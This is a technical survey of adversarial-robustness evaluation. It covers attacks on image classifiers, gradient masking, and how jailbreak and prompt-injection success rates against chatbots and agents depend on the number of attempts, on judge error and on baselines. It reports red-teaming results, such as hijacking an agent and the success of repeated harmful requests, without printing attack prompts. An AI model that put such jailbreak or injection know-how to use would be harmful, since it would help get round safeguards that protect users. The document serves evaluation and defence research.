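| Noisy gradient | The loss varies by at least 10% among 100 points very close to the image | EOT |
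| Discarded success | The attack fooled the model on the way but returned a later image that doesn't | Return the best image found |
| Unfinished search | The loss is still improving in the last ten steps | More steps or larger ones |
| Attack on the wrong model | The image fools the simplified copy used for the attack but not the real model | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Stuck in a bad region | The attack fails even with no limit on ε | A different loss |

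In the third failure, which had gone largely unnoticed, the attack returns its last image even when only an earlier one had fooled the model. Pintor and colleagues found this failure in the PGD code of the four most popular Python attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks).

To detect an unfinished search, the program tracks the best loss so far and calculates how much of its total improvement came in the last ten steps. If the best loss rose from 0.2 to 1.7 over the whole attack, and 0.3 of that came in the last ten steps, the share is 0.3/1.5 = 20%. A share of 1% or more triggers the warning. Two of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues later broke or discussed had been tested with only a few steps of PGD, one with 7 and the other with 10.

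The first four fixes are fairly mechanical. The last two require someone to understand the defence and design a better loss, which Pintor and colleagues say is hard to automate. They also stress that a stronger attack may exist even when there is no warning. Nor is a healthy-looking loss curve evidence of the model's robustness. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) found nearly the same average curves in models with quite different robust accuracies.

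### Planting an adversarial example

A more direct test of an attack is to run it on a problem with a known answer. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) does this by changing the defended model so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example.

1. Take a test image and draw random points around it, some well inside the budget and some exactly on its edge.
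2. Run all the points through the defended network, stopping before its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer that gives one label to the image and the inner points and another label to the edge points. It has to get all of them right.
4. Run the original attack on this new network. Every edge point is within the budget and has a different label, so the attack should find an adversarial example.
5. Run a random search with about the same number of queries, to check that the problem isn't too easy.

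The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the attack needs at least 0.95 to pass. Most of the defended network is unchanged, so anything that hampered the attack on the real model will probably hamper it here too.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, and eleven of the original evaluations failed. The lowest score was 0.04, for a defence by Sarkar and colleagues that nobody had yet broken. The attack had missed a planted example on 96% of images because of a bug: some layers kept updating their internal statistics, which changed the model while the attack was running. Fixing the bug and increasing the attack from 20 to 75 steps raised the score to 1.0, and the repaired attack cut the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

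The two evaluations that wrongly passed show the limits of the test. In one, the attack worked, but its users had set it to move images away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so it corrected some of the model's mistakes. The test can't catch this error because the modified network makes no mistakes on the original images. In the other, random search found the planted example more than 75% of the time, so even a poor attack could pass.

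The test would have revealed the problem with "Ensemble everything everywhere". When Zhang and colleagues ran it with the defence's original evaluation code, the attack found the planted example only 60% of the time.

### The same attack in different libraries

An evaluator who picks a strong attack may still get a weak implementation of it. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. AttackBench stops each attack at the same total number of forward and backward passes. It also keeps the best adversarial example found at any point, so an implementation isn't penalised for returning its last image instead of its best.

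The benchmark scores each attack by comparing its robustness curve with that of an ideal attack, which is an attack frontier built from all the tested attacks. The score, called optimality, is

$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}}$$

where ρ is the clean accuracy, ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the ideal attack breaks every image, and A is the area under each curve up to ε₀. Model A from the ten-image example has a clean accuracy of 0.9 and a largest distance of 20 grey levels, so ρε₀ is 18. If its listed distances are the best that any attack found, the smaller area is 8.2. A weaker attack with an area of 11 would score (18 − 11)/(18 − 8.2), or 71%. An attack that found nothing would score 0%.

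In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà and colleagues report that APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library, AdvLib, and 26% in another, ART. On model A, those scores would mean average distances of about 9.1 and 15.5 grey levels, counting anything above 20 as 20, so the model would look far more robust when tested with ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. They also found five programming errors, some of which stopped attacks from running.

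A high score means only that an attack comes close to the best of those tested. If all 102 implementations missed an adversarial example, the ideal attack misses it too. The score is also an average over particular models, so it doesn't show that an attack will work on a new kind of defence.

### Recent re-evaluations

The same mistakes still occur. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, describes two further cases of masking. In the first, TRADES, a form of adversarial training, appears more robust than it is under certain training settings. The second involves a family of defences that clean the input with an image generator before classifying it. Earlier evaluations of these defences computed the gradient through the generator incorrectly. *Auto-ART* concludes that no single procedure yet detects masking in every setting.

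Researchers studying model inversion attacks, which try to reconstruct training images from a trained model, have made the same error. Several defences against these attacks work by altering gradients. According to *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), evaluators kept testing these defences with fixed attacks and settings, and mistook the attacks' failure for privacy. Defences that protect training images usually make the model easier to fool with adversarial examples. Some had seemed to avoid this tradeoff, but they fitted it much better once the attacks were adapted to each defence.

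Adversarial training has held up best against stronger attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as robust in practice, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, lowers clean accuracy and doesn't protect against kinds of perturbation not used in training.

The main obstacle to better evaluations has been the expert time that an adaptive attack takes. In 2020, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* stated that such attacks cannot be automated. That is true of a fixed program like AutoAttack, but a language-model agent can read a defence's code and write an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures how well agents do this. The task suits automation because it is easy to verify a success by running the defended model on the altered images. If an agent fails to break a defence, though, the evaluator has to find out whether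 the defence is strong or the agent's attack was weak.

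## Attack success rates for language models

Researchers who test chatbots borrowed the attack success rate from work on image classifiers. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), the rate was first used to measure attacks on neural networks and later became the main measure for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot give harmful answers it would normally refuse to give. Each part of the image test has a rough counterpart in chatbot tests.

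| Test of an image classifier | Test of a chatbot |
|---|---|
| An image that the model labels correctly | A harmful request that the model should refuse |
| The perturbation budget, ε | The number of attempts, k |
| A wrong label | A judge's verdict that the answer is harmful |
| The error rate with no attack | The rate of harmful answers to plain requests |

The judge is usually a program, often another language model, but can be a person. The denominator of a chatbot's ASR also changes, normally to all the requests in the test, including any that the chatbot would have answered harmfully without an attack.

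### No norm for meaning

Researchers testing text classifiers, such as programs that sort film reviews into positive and negative, already had trouble finding a replacement for ε. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that a reader can always tell two different texts apart, so a change to a text can't be small in the way a change to a picture can. Counting the edits doesn't help much. Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" in "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" alters the meaning by changing one word, while a paraphrase can change nearly every word and keep the meaning.

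Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes made by two well-known attacks preserved the meaning of the text, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages were 3.28 and 2.70, below the researchers' minimum of 4. When they tightened one attack's limits to match people's judgments and added a grammar check, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The attack with the higher published success rate had looser limits than the other, and its search method was weaker when both had the same limits.

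Someone attacking a chatbot has even more freedom, because the prompt doesn't have to resemble any original. It only has to keep the same harmful aim, and no norm can guarantee that it does. If the reworded prompt asks for something harmless, a helpful answer is not a failure. The judge should therefore compare the answer with the original request, as the MLCommons benchmark does for disguised prompts.

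The number of attempts is an imperfect replacement for ε. On images, ε defines which changes count, and restarting PGD only raises the chance of finding an adversarial example that already exists. A chatbot's replies are usually partly random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. An extra attempt may therefore test a new prompt or just generate another reply to the same one.

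### Plain requests, asked 100 times

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how much repetition alone raises the attack success rate. They sent each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023. They used a temperature (which controls how random the model's choice of words is) of 0.8, the default in the software they ran. They counted a request as a success if at least one of its 100 answers was a success.

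| How the answers were judged | Requests with a success |
|---|---|
| No phrase from a list of refusals | 100% |
| A trained classifier | 80% |
| A language model with written scoring rules | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the researchers | about 42% |

With one answer per request, all three automated judges had put the rate at 0%.

The 100% means only that every request got at least one answer without a listed refusal phrase, and some of those answers were incoherent. The scoring rules behind the 50% are stricter. A refusal scores zero, and any other answer gets marks from 1 to 5 for how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, which combine as

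$$\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

An answer counts as a success if its score is above 0.5. Marks of 3 and 3 give exactly 0.5 and fail, while 4 and 3 give 0.625 and pass. Nobody had checked this judge against independent human labels, and the manual reading had no fixed criteria, so both lower figures are rough.

Even so, 50% is a high rate without any attack. The best of the eight jailbreaks in the study reached 30% on the same model under the same judge, with one to 25 answers per request depending on the jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving the plain requests as many tries as the attack gets, and also reporting a single-try baseline. Comparing the attack with the equal-tries baseline shows what the rewording adds, while the single-try baseline shows the effect of the whole procedure, including the extra tries.

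The choice of judge mattered even more for one of the jailbreaks. Across three models, it succeeded in 144 of 150 cases according to the refusal-phrase check, but in only 4 according to the stricter judge. One model merely restated the request in 31 of its 50 final answers.

### A baseline for every system

The MLCommons benchmark includes a baseline measurement. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first as written and then inside eleven kinds of jailbreak. The baseline unsafe-response rate is the share of answers to the plain requests that violate the benchmark's safety standard, and the ASR is the same share under attack. The difference between the two rates is called the "Resilience Gap".

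| Kind of harm | No attack | Under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven kinds | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The jailbreaks caused nearly all the unsafe answers about violent crimes, but the models gave slightly more unsafe answers about sexual content when asked plainly than when jailbroken. The ASR alone doesn't show this difference, because it is about the same for both categories. The baselines for single kinds of harm are rough, since 1.56% is only three answers out of 192.

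Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. They may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge may have failed to understand the answers. Maple and colleagues say the results can't distinguish these explanations.

Both rates count individual answers, so sending more attack prompts doesn't automatically raise the ASR. The 18.65% ASR is an average over eleven jailbreaks, and an attacker who tried all of them on each request would probably succeed more often. The baseline doesn't describe typical harmful requests, because MLCommons chose requests that at least two of twelve models had answered unsafely in an earlier screening, and preferred those that most of the twelve had handled safely.

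### What many attempts do to a small chance

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With p = 1%, it grows like this:

| Attempts | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 392 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one success | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% | 98% |

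The formula also shows how the attack success rate on Llama 2 could go from 0% to 50%. If each answer has only a 0.7% chance of being a success, the chance of at least one success in 100 answers is about 50%, and 50 single answers would most likely include none.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) examines a published comparison in which a new method had an attack success rate of 89% on one model and an older method had 31%. The new method collected 392 answers per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a request counted as broken if the highest-scoring answer was harmful. The older method got one final answer per request. The 58-point gap is therefore not evidence that the new method works better per attempt.

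Changing the number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a jailbreak that ran five separate searches had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for another that got a single answer. When the first ran only one search and the second got five answers, the rates were 16% and 66%. Running fewer searches also gave the first jailbreak fewer starting points, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.

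### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two attack success rates (ASRs) makes sense if the comparison meets two conditions. *Conceptual coherence* requires that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing. *Measurement validity* requires that each rate estimate its quantity well. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients it had. Comparing an ASR based on the best of 392 answers with one based on a single answer fails for the same reason, and confidence intervals don't fix the problem.

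To meet the first condition, researchers must state what counts as harmful, which requests the test is meant to represent, what the attacker may do, and how they combine several attempts into one result.

Their experiment shows how much that last choice matters. They sent 100 requests to Llama 2 13B Chat and collected 49 answers to each request under every setting. The share of single answers judged harmful stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 49 rose with temperature. On the smaller 7B version, the single-answer rate also rose more noticeably than on the 13B.

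The success rate over 49 attempts can rise while the single-attempt rate stays the same. Suppose a model always answers 20 of 100 requests harmfully and never does so for the other 80. Both rates are 20%. If every request instead gets a harmful answer 20% of the time, the single-attempt rate is still 20%, but nearly every request succeeds at least once in 49 attempts. Raising the temperature moved the real model part of the way from the first case to the second. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a single attempt, but fewer had almost no chance of succeeding.

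Published figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, also seem to lie between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a success rate against the Anthropic model of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had a 4.7% chance of success against every target, the formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. Some targets were probably much harder than others, so using an average p in the formula overstates the success rate after repeated attempts.

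An earlier study had given 17 jailbreaks about 50 tries each but plain requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent that study's 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% got at least one answer judged harmful. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had reached 88%, and most had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but repeating plain requests was clearly a strong baseline.

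Many of the 160 requests weren't really harmful, so the 83% doesn't measure how often the model was unsafe on harmful requests. The choice of requests can make a test like this invalid before anyone attacks the model. One request asked about the paid subscription model of adult websites. Ten others were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues concluded that answering would clearly break the rules in only one case, with seven borderline and two clearly allowed.

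### How often the judge is wrong

Anyone can check whether an attack on an image classifier succeeded by comparing the new label with the correct one. For a chatbot, a judge has to decide whether the answer is harmful, and it can mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. The measured attack success rate (ASR) can therefore be too high as well as too low, so it doesn't give even a one-sided bound on the model's robustness.

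*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with people on answers produced under attack.

1. The researchers ran five attacks, one of them just repeated plain requests, on four open models with 100 harmful requests.
2. One judge scored the answers, and only those it flagged as harmful went to people.
3. People rated 6,642 flagged answers from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful.
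4. Four other judges scored the answers. To compare them, the researchers used a subset of 2,746 answers with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each model and attack.

The four judges were only slightly more accurate than guessing, which would have scored 50%. Changing a judge's threshold wouldn't have helped much. On answers from one model, a judge called JailJudge had a 48% to 64% chance, depending on the attack, of scoring a random harmful answer above a random harmless one.

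The title overstates the result, because the first judge had already flagged every answer in the test as harmful. That removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The paper also reports that 1,437 of the 6,642 answers were harmful but gives the share as 78%, when it is 22%. The count is probably right, because the number of answers falls as the ratings rise. If so, people disagreed with the first judge on nearly four in five answers.

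*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) found much better results on ordinary mixtures of answers. The best of six judges, JADES, agreed with people on 92.3% of 400 answers that included refusals, and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks as successful. JADES and this set of answers come from the same earlier paper, which may have raised JADES's score, but JADES also came first on a second set.

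The more attempts an attack makes per request, the more likely a judge is to wrongly record a success. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. If an attack gets 50 tries per request and never produces a harmful answer, the judge will still count 39.5% of the requests as broken, provided its errors are independent. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that made up to 10,000 attempts per request appeared to be the best in the paper's main example, but ranked last after a correction for judge error.

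### Correcting the rate

The correction multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. Mu's second set has 330 answers, none of them refusals, and people labelled 73 as successful attacks. For the JailbreakBench judge, Mu's percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Flagged by the judge | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Successful according to people | 55 | 18 |
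| Failed according to people | 30 | 227 |

The judge flagged 85 of the 330 answers, an ASR of 25.8%. Its precision was 55/85, or 64.7%, so the corrected ASR is

$$25.8\% \times 64.7\% = 16.7\%$$

But the human-labeled rate was 73/330, or 22.1%, so the correction made the estimate worse. It removed the judge's 30 false alarms without adding the 18 successes that the judge had missed. Dividing the corrected estimate by recall, the share of real successes that the judge caught (55/73, or 75.3%), gives 22.1%.

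*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects only for precision, and its human labels can't show how many harmful answers the first judge missed. How much this matters depends on the judge. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested judges on 596 answers that people had labelled. A specialised classifier had a precision of 83.5% and a recall of 97.4%, so correcting for precision alone would be nearly enough. Three general chat models used as judges had recalls between 6% and 65%. Gao recommends reporting the precision-corrected ASR together with the judge's precision and recall.

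Precision also changes with the true success rate, so a figure measured on one attack may be wrong for another. The measured ASR is

$$\text{measured ASR} = \text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

where α is the true rate, TPR is the judge's recall and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%. If the true rate is 10%, this judge reports 36% and its precision is 25%. If the true rate is 50%, it reports 60% and its precision is 75%. The paper recommends estimating both error rates from answers that people have labelled, and then solving for α:

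$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

This correction works only if the labelled answers resemble the ones in the test. On its labelled answers, the MLCommons judge missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as unsafe. With those error rates, the benchmark's reported rate could never be below 37.9%, yet it was 18.65% under attack. Solving for α gives an impossible −42%. The judge must have made far fewer false alarms on the benchmark's own answers, perhaps because more of them were plain refusals. Nobody can therefore use these figures to correct the published rates. Maple and colleagues also warn against treating the absolute rates as precise.

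Using the same judge for two models doesn't make their rates comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with a true attack success rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones for the first system, but 90% and 30% for the second. They also cite a jailbreak study in which changing the judge reversed the order of two models. A rule-based judge gave 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

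### Real attackers can retry

A success rate measured over many attempts is still legitimate, because someone who wants a harmful answer can ask again and may need only one success. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), makes this case for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending email. CAISI tried to hijack an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to make it do five harmful or unauthorised tasks. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt per attack and 80% with 25, and the second figure is more realistic for an attacker who can easily retry.

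Reports should state the number of attempts behind an attack success rate, just as they should state ε for robust accuracy. A curve of success rate against number of attempts is better, because it distinguishes a model that occasionally fails on every request from one that always fails on a few. The right number of attempts depends on the product. Hundreds are realistic for someone running an open-weight model at home, but less so if a company suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests.

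Developers don't yet report attack success rates in a standard way. In a 2026 comparison of safety documents, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 4.8 at several numbers of attempts, from 1 to 200, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 and Google published no such test for Gemini 3. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives the attacker's budget in dollars instead of attempts. Its estimates for reliably jailbreaking four models range from $24 for the weakest area of Grok 4.5 to more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

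## Reporting a robustness result

Researchers who test image classifiers are closer to a shared way of reporting than those who test chatbots, although no official body has set one. Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for evaluations in 2019, and Croce and colleagues built RobustBench, which runs the same test, AutoAttack, on every model it ranks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* attributes AutoAttack's popularity to the checklist's advice to use varied attacks and confirm that they have converged.

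### The 2019 checklist

The checklist has 25 main items at three levels of seriousness.

| Level | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Severe flaws, which can invalidate the whole result | 9 | No precise threat model, no adaptive attack, no clean accuracy, no code or trained model |
| Common pitfalls, which are important where they apply but don't apply to many kinds of defence | 9 | Several near-identical attacks, no gradient-free attack, comparison with a defence that someone has already broken |
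| Special cases, which matter for fewer defences | 7 | No random-noise attack, no per-image worst case, a new attack that nobody has tried on a weak model |

The first item under "severe flaws" is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. Carlini and colleagues call the items neither necessary nor sufficient. They included each one because they knew of several failed evaluations in which it would have exposed the mistake. The list therefore records the errors common in early 2019, and they expected other errors to replace these. They point out that some of the strongest defences, such as that of Mądry and colleagues, don't meet every item. For each item, an evaluator can still either do the check or explain why it doesn't apply.

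An evaluation should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, but the defender may hide a small piece of information if it is easy to replace after a leak and impossible to extract by querying the model. Fresh random numbers for each prediction meet both conditions. If the defence instead adds the same random vector to every output, an attacker can extract the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

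Other items concern the write-up. If a defence can refuse to classify suspicious images, the report should show how clean accuracy falls as it refuses more of them. If a paper claimed 99% accuracy for an earlier defence and a later attack cut that to 80%, the report should compare against 80%. Carlini and colleagues also prefer a short table of different attacks, each tuned to the defence, to a long table of similar ones. They ask for the trained model, the source code and a one-line command that classifies an image with the full defence, so that others don't have to rebuild it. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the ICLR 2018 defences, rebuilding them took five times as long as testing their security.

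The checklist omits the number of test images and confidence intervals, and it puts random noise and the per-image worst case in the least urgent group. It is meant for people who propose defences, and it mainly addresses the risk that an attack fails because it is weak. Someone who reports a new attack or measures an existing model needs the sample size and baselines at least as much.

### How RobustBench works

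Croce and colleagues accept a classifier into their ranking only if its gradients with respect to the image are generally nonzero, it always gives the same output for the same image, and it does not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often only make gradient attacks harder, and testing them properly requires an attack written for each one. The rules also exclude some legitimate methods, such as randomised smoothing.

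A submission also needs a public paper and the trained model, which the submitter can share privately. The organisers then run AutoAttack themselves. They may list a model they haven't received, but they mark its score as unverified and can remove it later.

The table gives the highest robust accuracy in each ranking in April and May 2026, with figures from RobustBench and its documentation by Croce and colleagues.

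| Data set | Budget (0-to-1 scale) | Images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 10,000 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 10,000 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 10,000 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 5,000 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the same model first for CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) counted 98 robust models in that ranking, all published between 2018 and 2024, so a more robust model may exist that nobody has submitted.

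### How a stronger attack changes a score

Anyone who finds an attack that lowers a model's robust accuracy can submit the new figure to RobustBench, which shows it beside the AutoAttack result and ranks the model by the lower of the two. AutoAttack also prints a warning when Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues added the warning because of k-Winners-Take-All. AutoAttack had put that defence's robust accuracy at 18.50%, but running Square Attack 30 times instead of once lowered it to 7.40%.

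Some corrections matter more than their size suggests. Four entries each add a component to a robust model already in the ranking, and each addition looked like an improvement under AutoAttack.

| Addition | Data set | Original model | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another model | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
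| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable Neural ODE | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

For MeanSparse, which makes a network's internal values sparser, the stronger attack was APGD with BPDA. For Stable Neural ODE, it was AutoAttack plus adversarial examples transferred from the original model. Under these attacks, all four apparent gains became losses, though two were well under a point, according to RobustBench and its CIFAR-100 ranking. On AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse would rank first on both data sets and Stable Neural ODE would rank fifth on CIFAR-10 instead of sixteenth. A gain of a point or two over a published model is therefore weak evidence that a new component improves robustness until someone has attacked that component directly.

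### What the ranking leaves out

The ranking doesn't include confidence intervals. The top two ImageNet models differ by 0.12 points, or six of the 5,000 test images, while a score near 60% on that many images has a margin of error of about 1.4 points.

The CIFAR-10 ranking also gives little idea of how much clean accuracy a model loses by being made robust. It includes one model with ordinary training, whose clean accuracy is 94.78%, only 1.1 points above that of the top-ranked model. But the top-ranked model is a much larger network that trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images, so the comparison is unfair to ordinary training. *VanillaBench* compares the robust models with many ordinary ones, and notes that differences in architecture affect this comparison too.

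Each ranking covers one norm and one budget, so it doesn't show how robust a model is to other kinds of change. *Auto-ART* describes MultiRobustBench, a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. Under the most damaging attack for each model, robust accuracy fell below random guessing. The strongest settings probably account for much of that drop, so the result doesn't show that the models are useless at customary budgets.

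Finally, the scores are upper bounds on robustness. Croce and colleagues don't measure lower bounds, which require proofs, because proofs often badly underestimate the robustness of models that weren't trained to make such proofs easier. They also state that a good score doesn't guarantee that a model is safe to deploy.

### What official texts ask for

Official guidance is much less specific than either the checklist or the ranking. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a NIST draft open for comment until 18 December 2026, defines terms and classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It is intended to give other standards and practice guides a common language. An evaluator can use its vocabulary to write a threat model, but its abstract mentions no minimum robust accuracy.

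Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and names adversarial examples among the threats that security measures should address. It does not specify a norm, a value of ε or a minimum robust accuracy. Any such requirement would have to come from harmonised standards, which are meant to supply the technical detail. According to *Auto-ART*, a legal analysis by Panfili and colleagues found difficulties in setting those standards.

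A robustness threshold would mean little without a specified attack. Cinà and colleagues warn that a model could pass certification under a weak attack and still be easy to fool with a better one. For example, a requirement of 50% robust accuracy at 8/255 would be far easier to meet with a poor implementation of APGD than with a good one.

### How often papers report the details

*Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025) counts what 231 experimental studies reported. The studies apply generative adversarial networks (pairs of networks trained against each other) to computer security, a neighbouring field, so the share of studies reporting each item may differ for papers on image classifiers.

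| Item reported | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with another method | 207 | 89.6% |
| Test with components removed | 31 | 13.4% |
| Public material from the authors, such as code | 17 | 7.4% |
| Repeated runs | 16 | 6.9% |
| Random seeds | 2 | 0.9% |

Nearly all the studies had something to compare their method with, but very few gave readers the means to repeat the comparison.

The counts for image classifiers come from small samples. Athalye and colleagues found complete public code for four of the nine defences they examined in 2018. Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reported that code was available for all thirteen defences it examined, though sometimes only on request. Risse and colleagues' finding that 12 of 22 papers used a single threshold also comes from a small sample. Missing details matter more because few people recheck published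 results. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that there was one re-evaluation for every ten papers proposing a defence.

### From one photograph to an experiment

TensorFlow's notebook applies FGSM to one photograph of a Labrador. The following steps turn it into a reportable experiment using the same classifier, MobileNetV2.

1. Write down the claim. Here it is that MobileNetV2 classifies at most a certain share of ImageNet photographs correctly when an attacker may change every pixel value by one grey level. The experiment will fill in the share.
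2. State the threat model. The attacker wants any wrong label, has the model's weights, and can edit the 224 × 224 image after resizing and cropping. Pixel values don't have to be whole grey levels.
3. Fix the images. Draw 1,000 of the 50,000 validation photographs with a recorded random seed and save the list before running any attack. Draw another 100 for trying out settings.
4. Fix the budget. The main result uses ℓ∞ with ε = 1/255 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 0.008 on the notebook's scale of −1 to 1. At the customary 4/255, Croce and colleagues list an ordinary ResNet-50 at 0.00%, so MobileNetV2 would probably have no correct answers left to count. Run 2/255 and 4/255 as well, to give a rough curve.
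5. Choose the baselines: no attack, one draw of random-sign noise at the same ε, and FGSM.
6. Record the attack settings. PGD takes 50 steps of 0.25/255 from each of five random starts, using the cross-entropy loss. AutoAttack runs in its standard version. Give the name and version of each library, since implementations of the same attack vary so much.
7. Run the sanity checks on the 100 spare photographs. PGD should beat FGSM, a larger ε should never reduce success, and doubling the steps should change little. At ε = 0.5, accuracy should be close to 0.1%, which is chance with 1,000 classes.
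8. Analyse the results image by image. Count a photograph as correct only if the model gets it right in every condition, and calculate a Wilson interval for the share that remains.
9. Release the code, the image list, the exact model weights, the result for each image, and a single command that reproduces the table.

The main loop is short. Each entry in `ok` records whether the model was still right.

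```
for x, y in image_list:                    # fixed before any attack
    ok = {}
    ok["clean"] = (model(x) == y)
    ok["noise"] = (model(clip(x + eps * random_signs())) == y)

    for attack in [FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack]:
        ok[attack] = ok["clean"]           # the attacker may leave x alone
        for seed in seeds[attack]:
            if ok[attack]:
                x_adv = attack(model, x, y, eps, seed)
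                require max(abs(x_adv - x)) <= eps + 1e-6
                require all pixels of x_adv in [0, 1]
                ok[attack] = (model(x_adv) == y)

    ok["worst"] = all(ok.values())
    save(x, ok)

clean_accuracy  = mean of ok["clean"]
robust_accuracy = mean of ok["worst"]
attack_success  = 1 - robust_accuracy / clean_accuracy
```

The classifier's scaling to the range −1 to 1 belongs inside `model`, so that ε is measured on the inputs before scaling. The tolerance of 10⁻⁶ allows for floating-point rounding.

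The finished table might look like this. **All the numbers are invented.**

| Condition, ε = 1/255 | Correct, of 1,000 | Accuracy | Broken, of 720 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 720 | 72.0% | – | – |
| Random-sign noise, one draw | 716 | 71.6% | 9 | 1.3% |
| FGSM | 95 | 9.5% | 625 | 86.8% |
| PGD, any of five starts | 16 | 1.6% | 704 | 97.8% |
| AutoAttack | 15 | 1.5% | 705 | 97.9% |
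| Worst case for each image | 14 | 1.4% | 706 | 98.1% |

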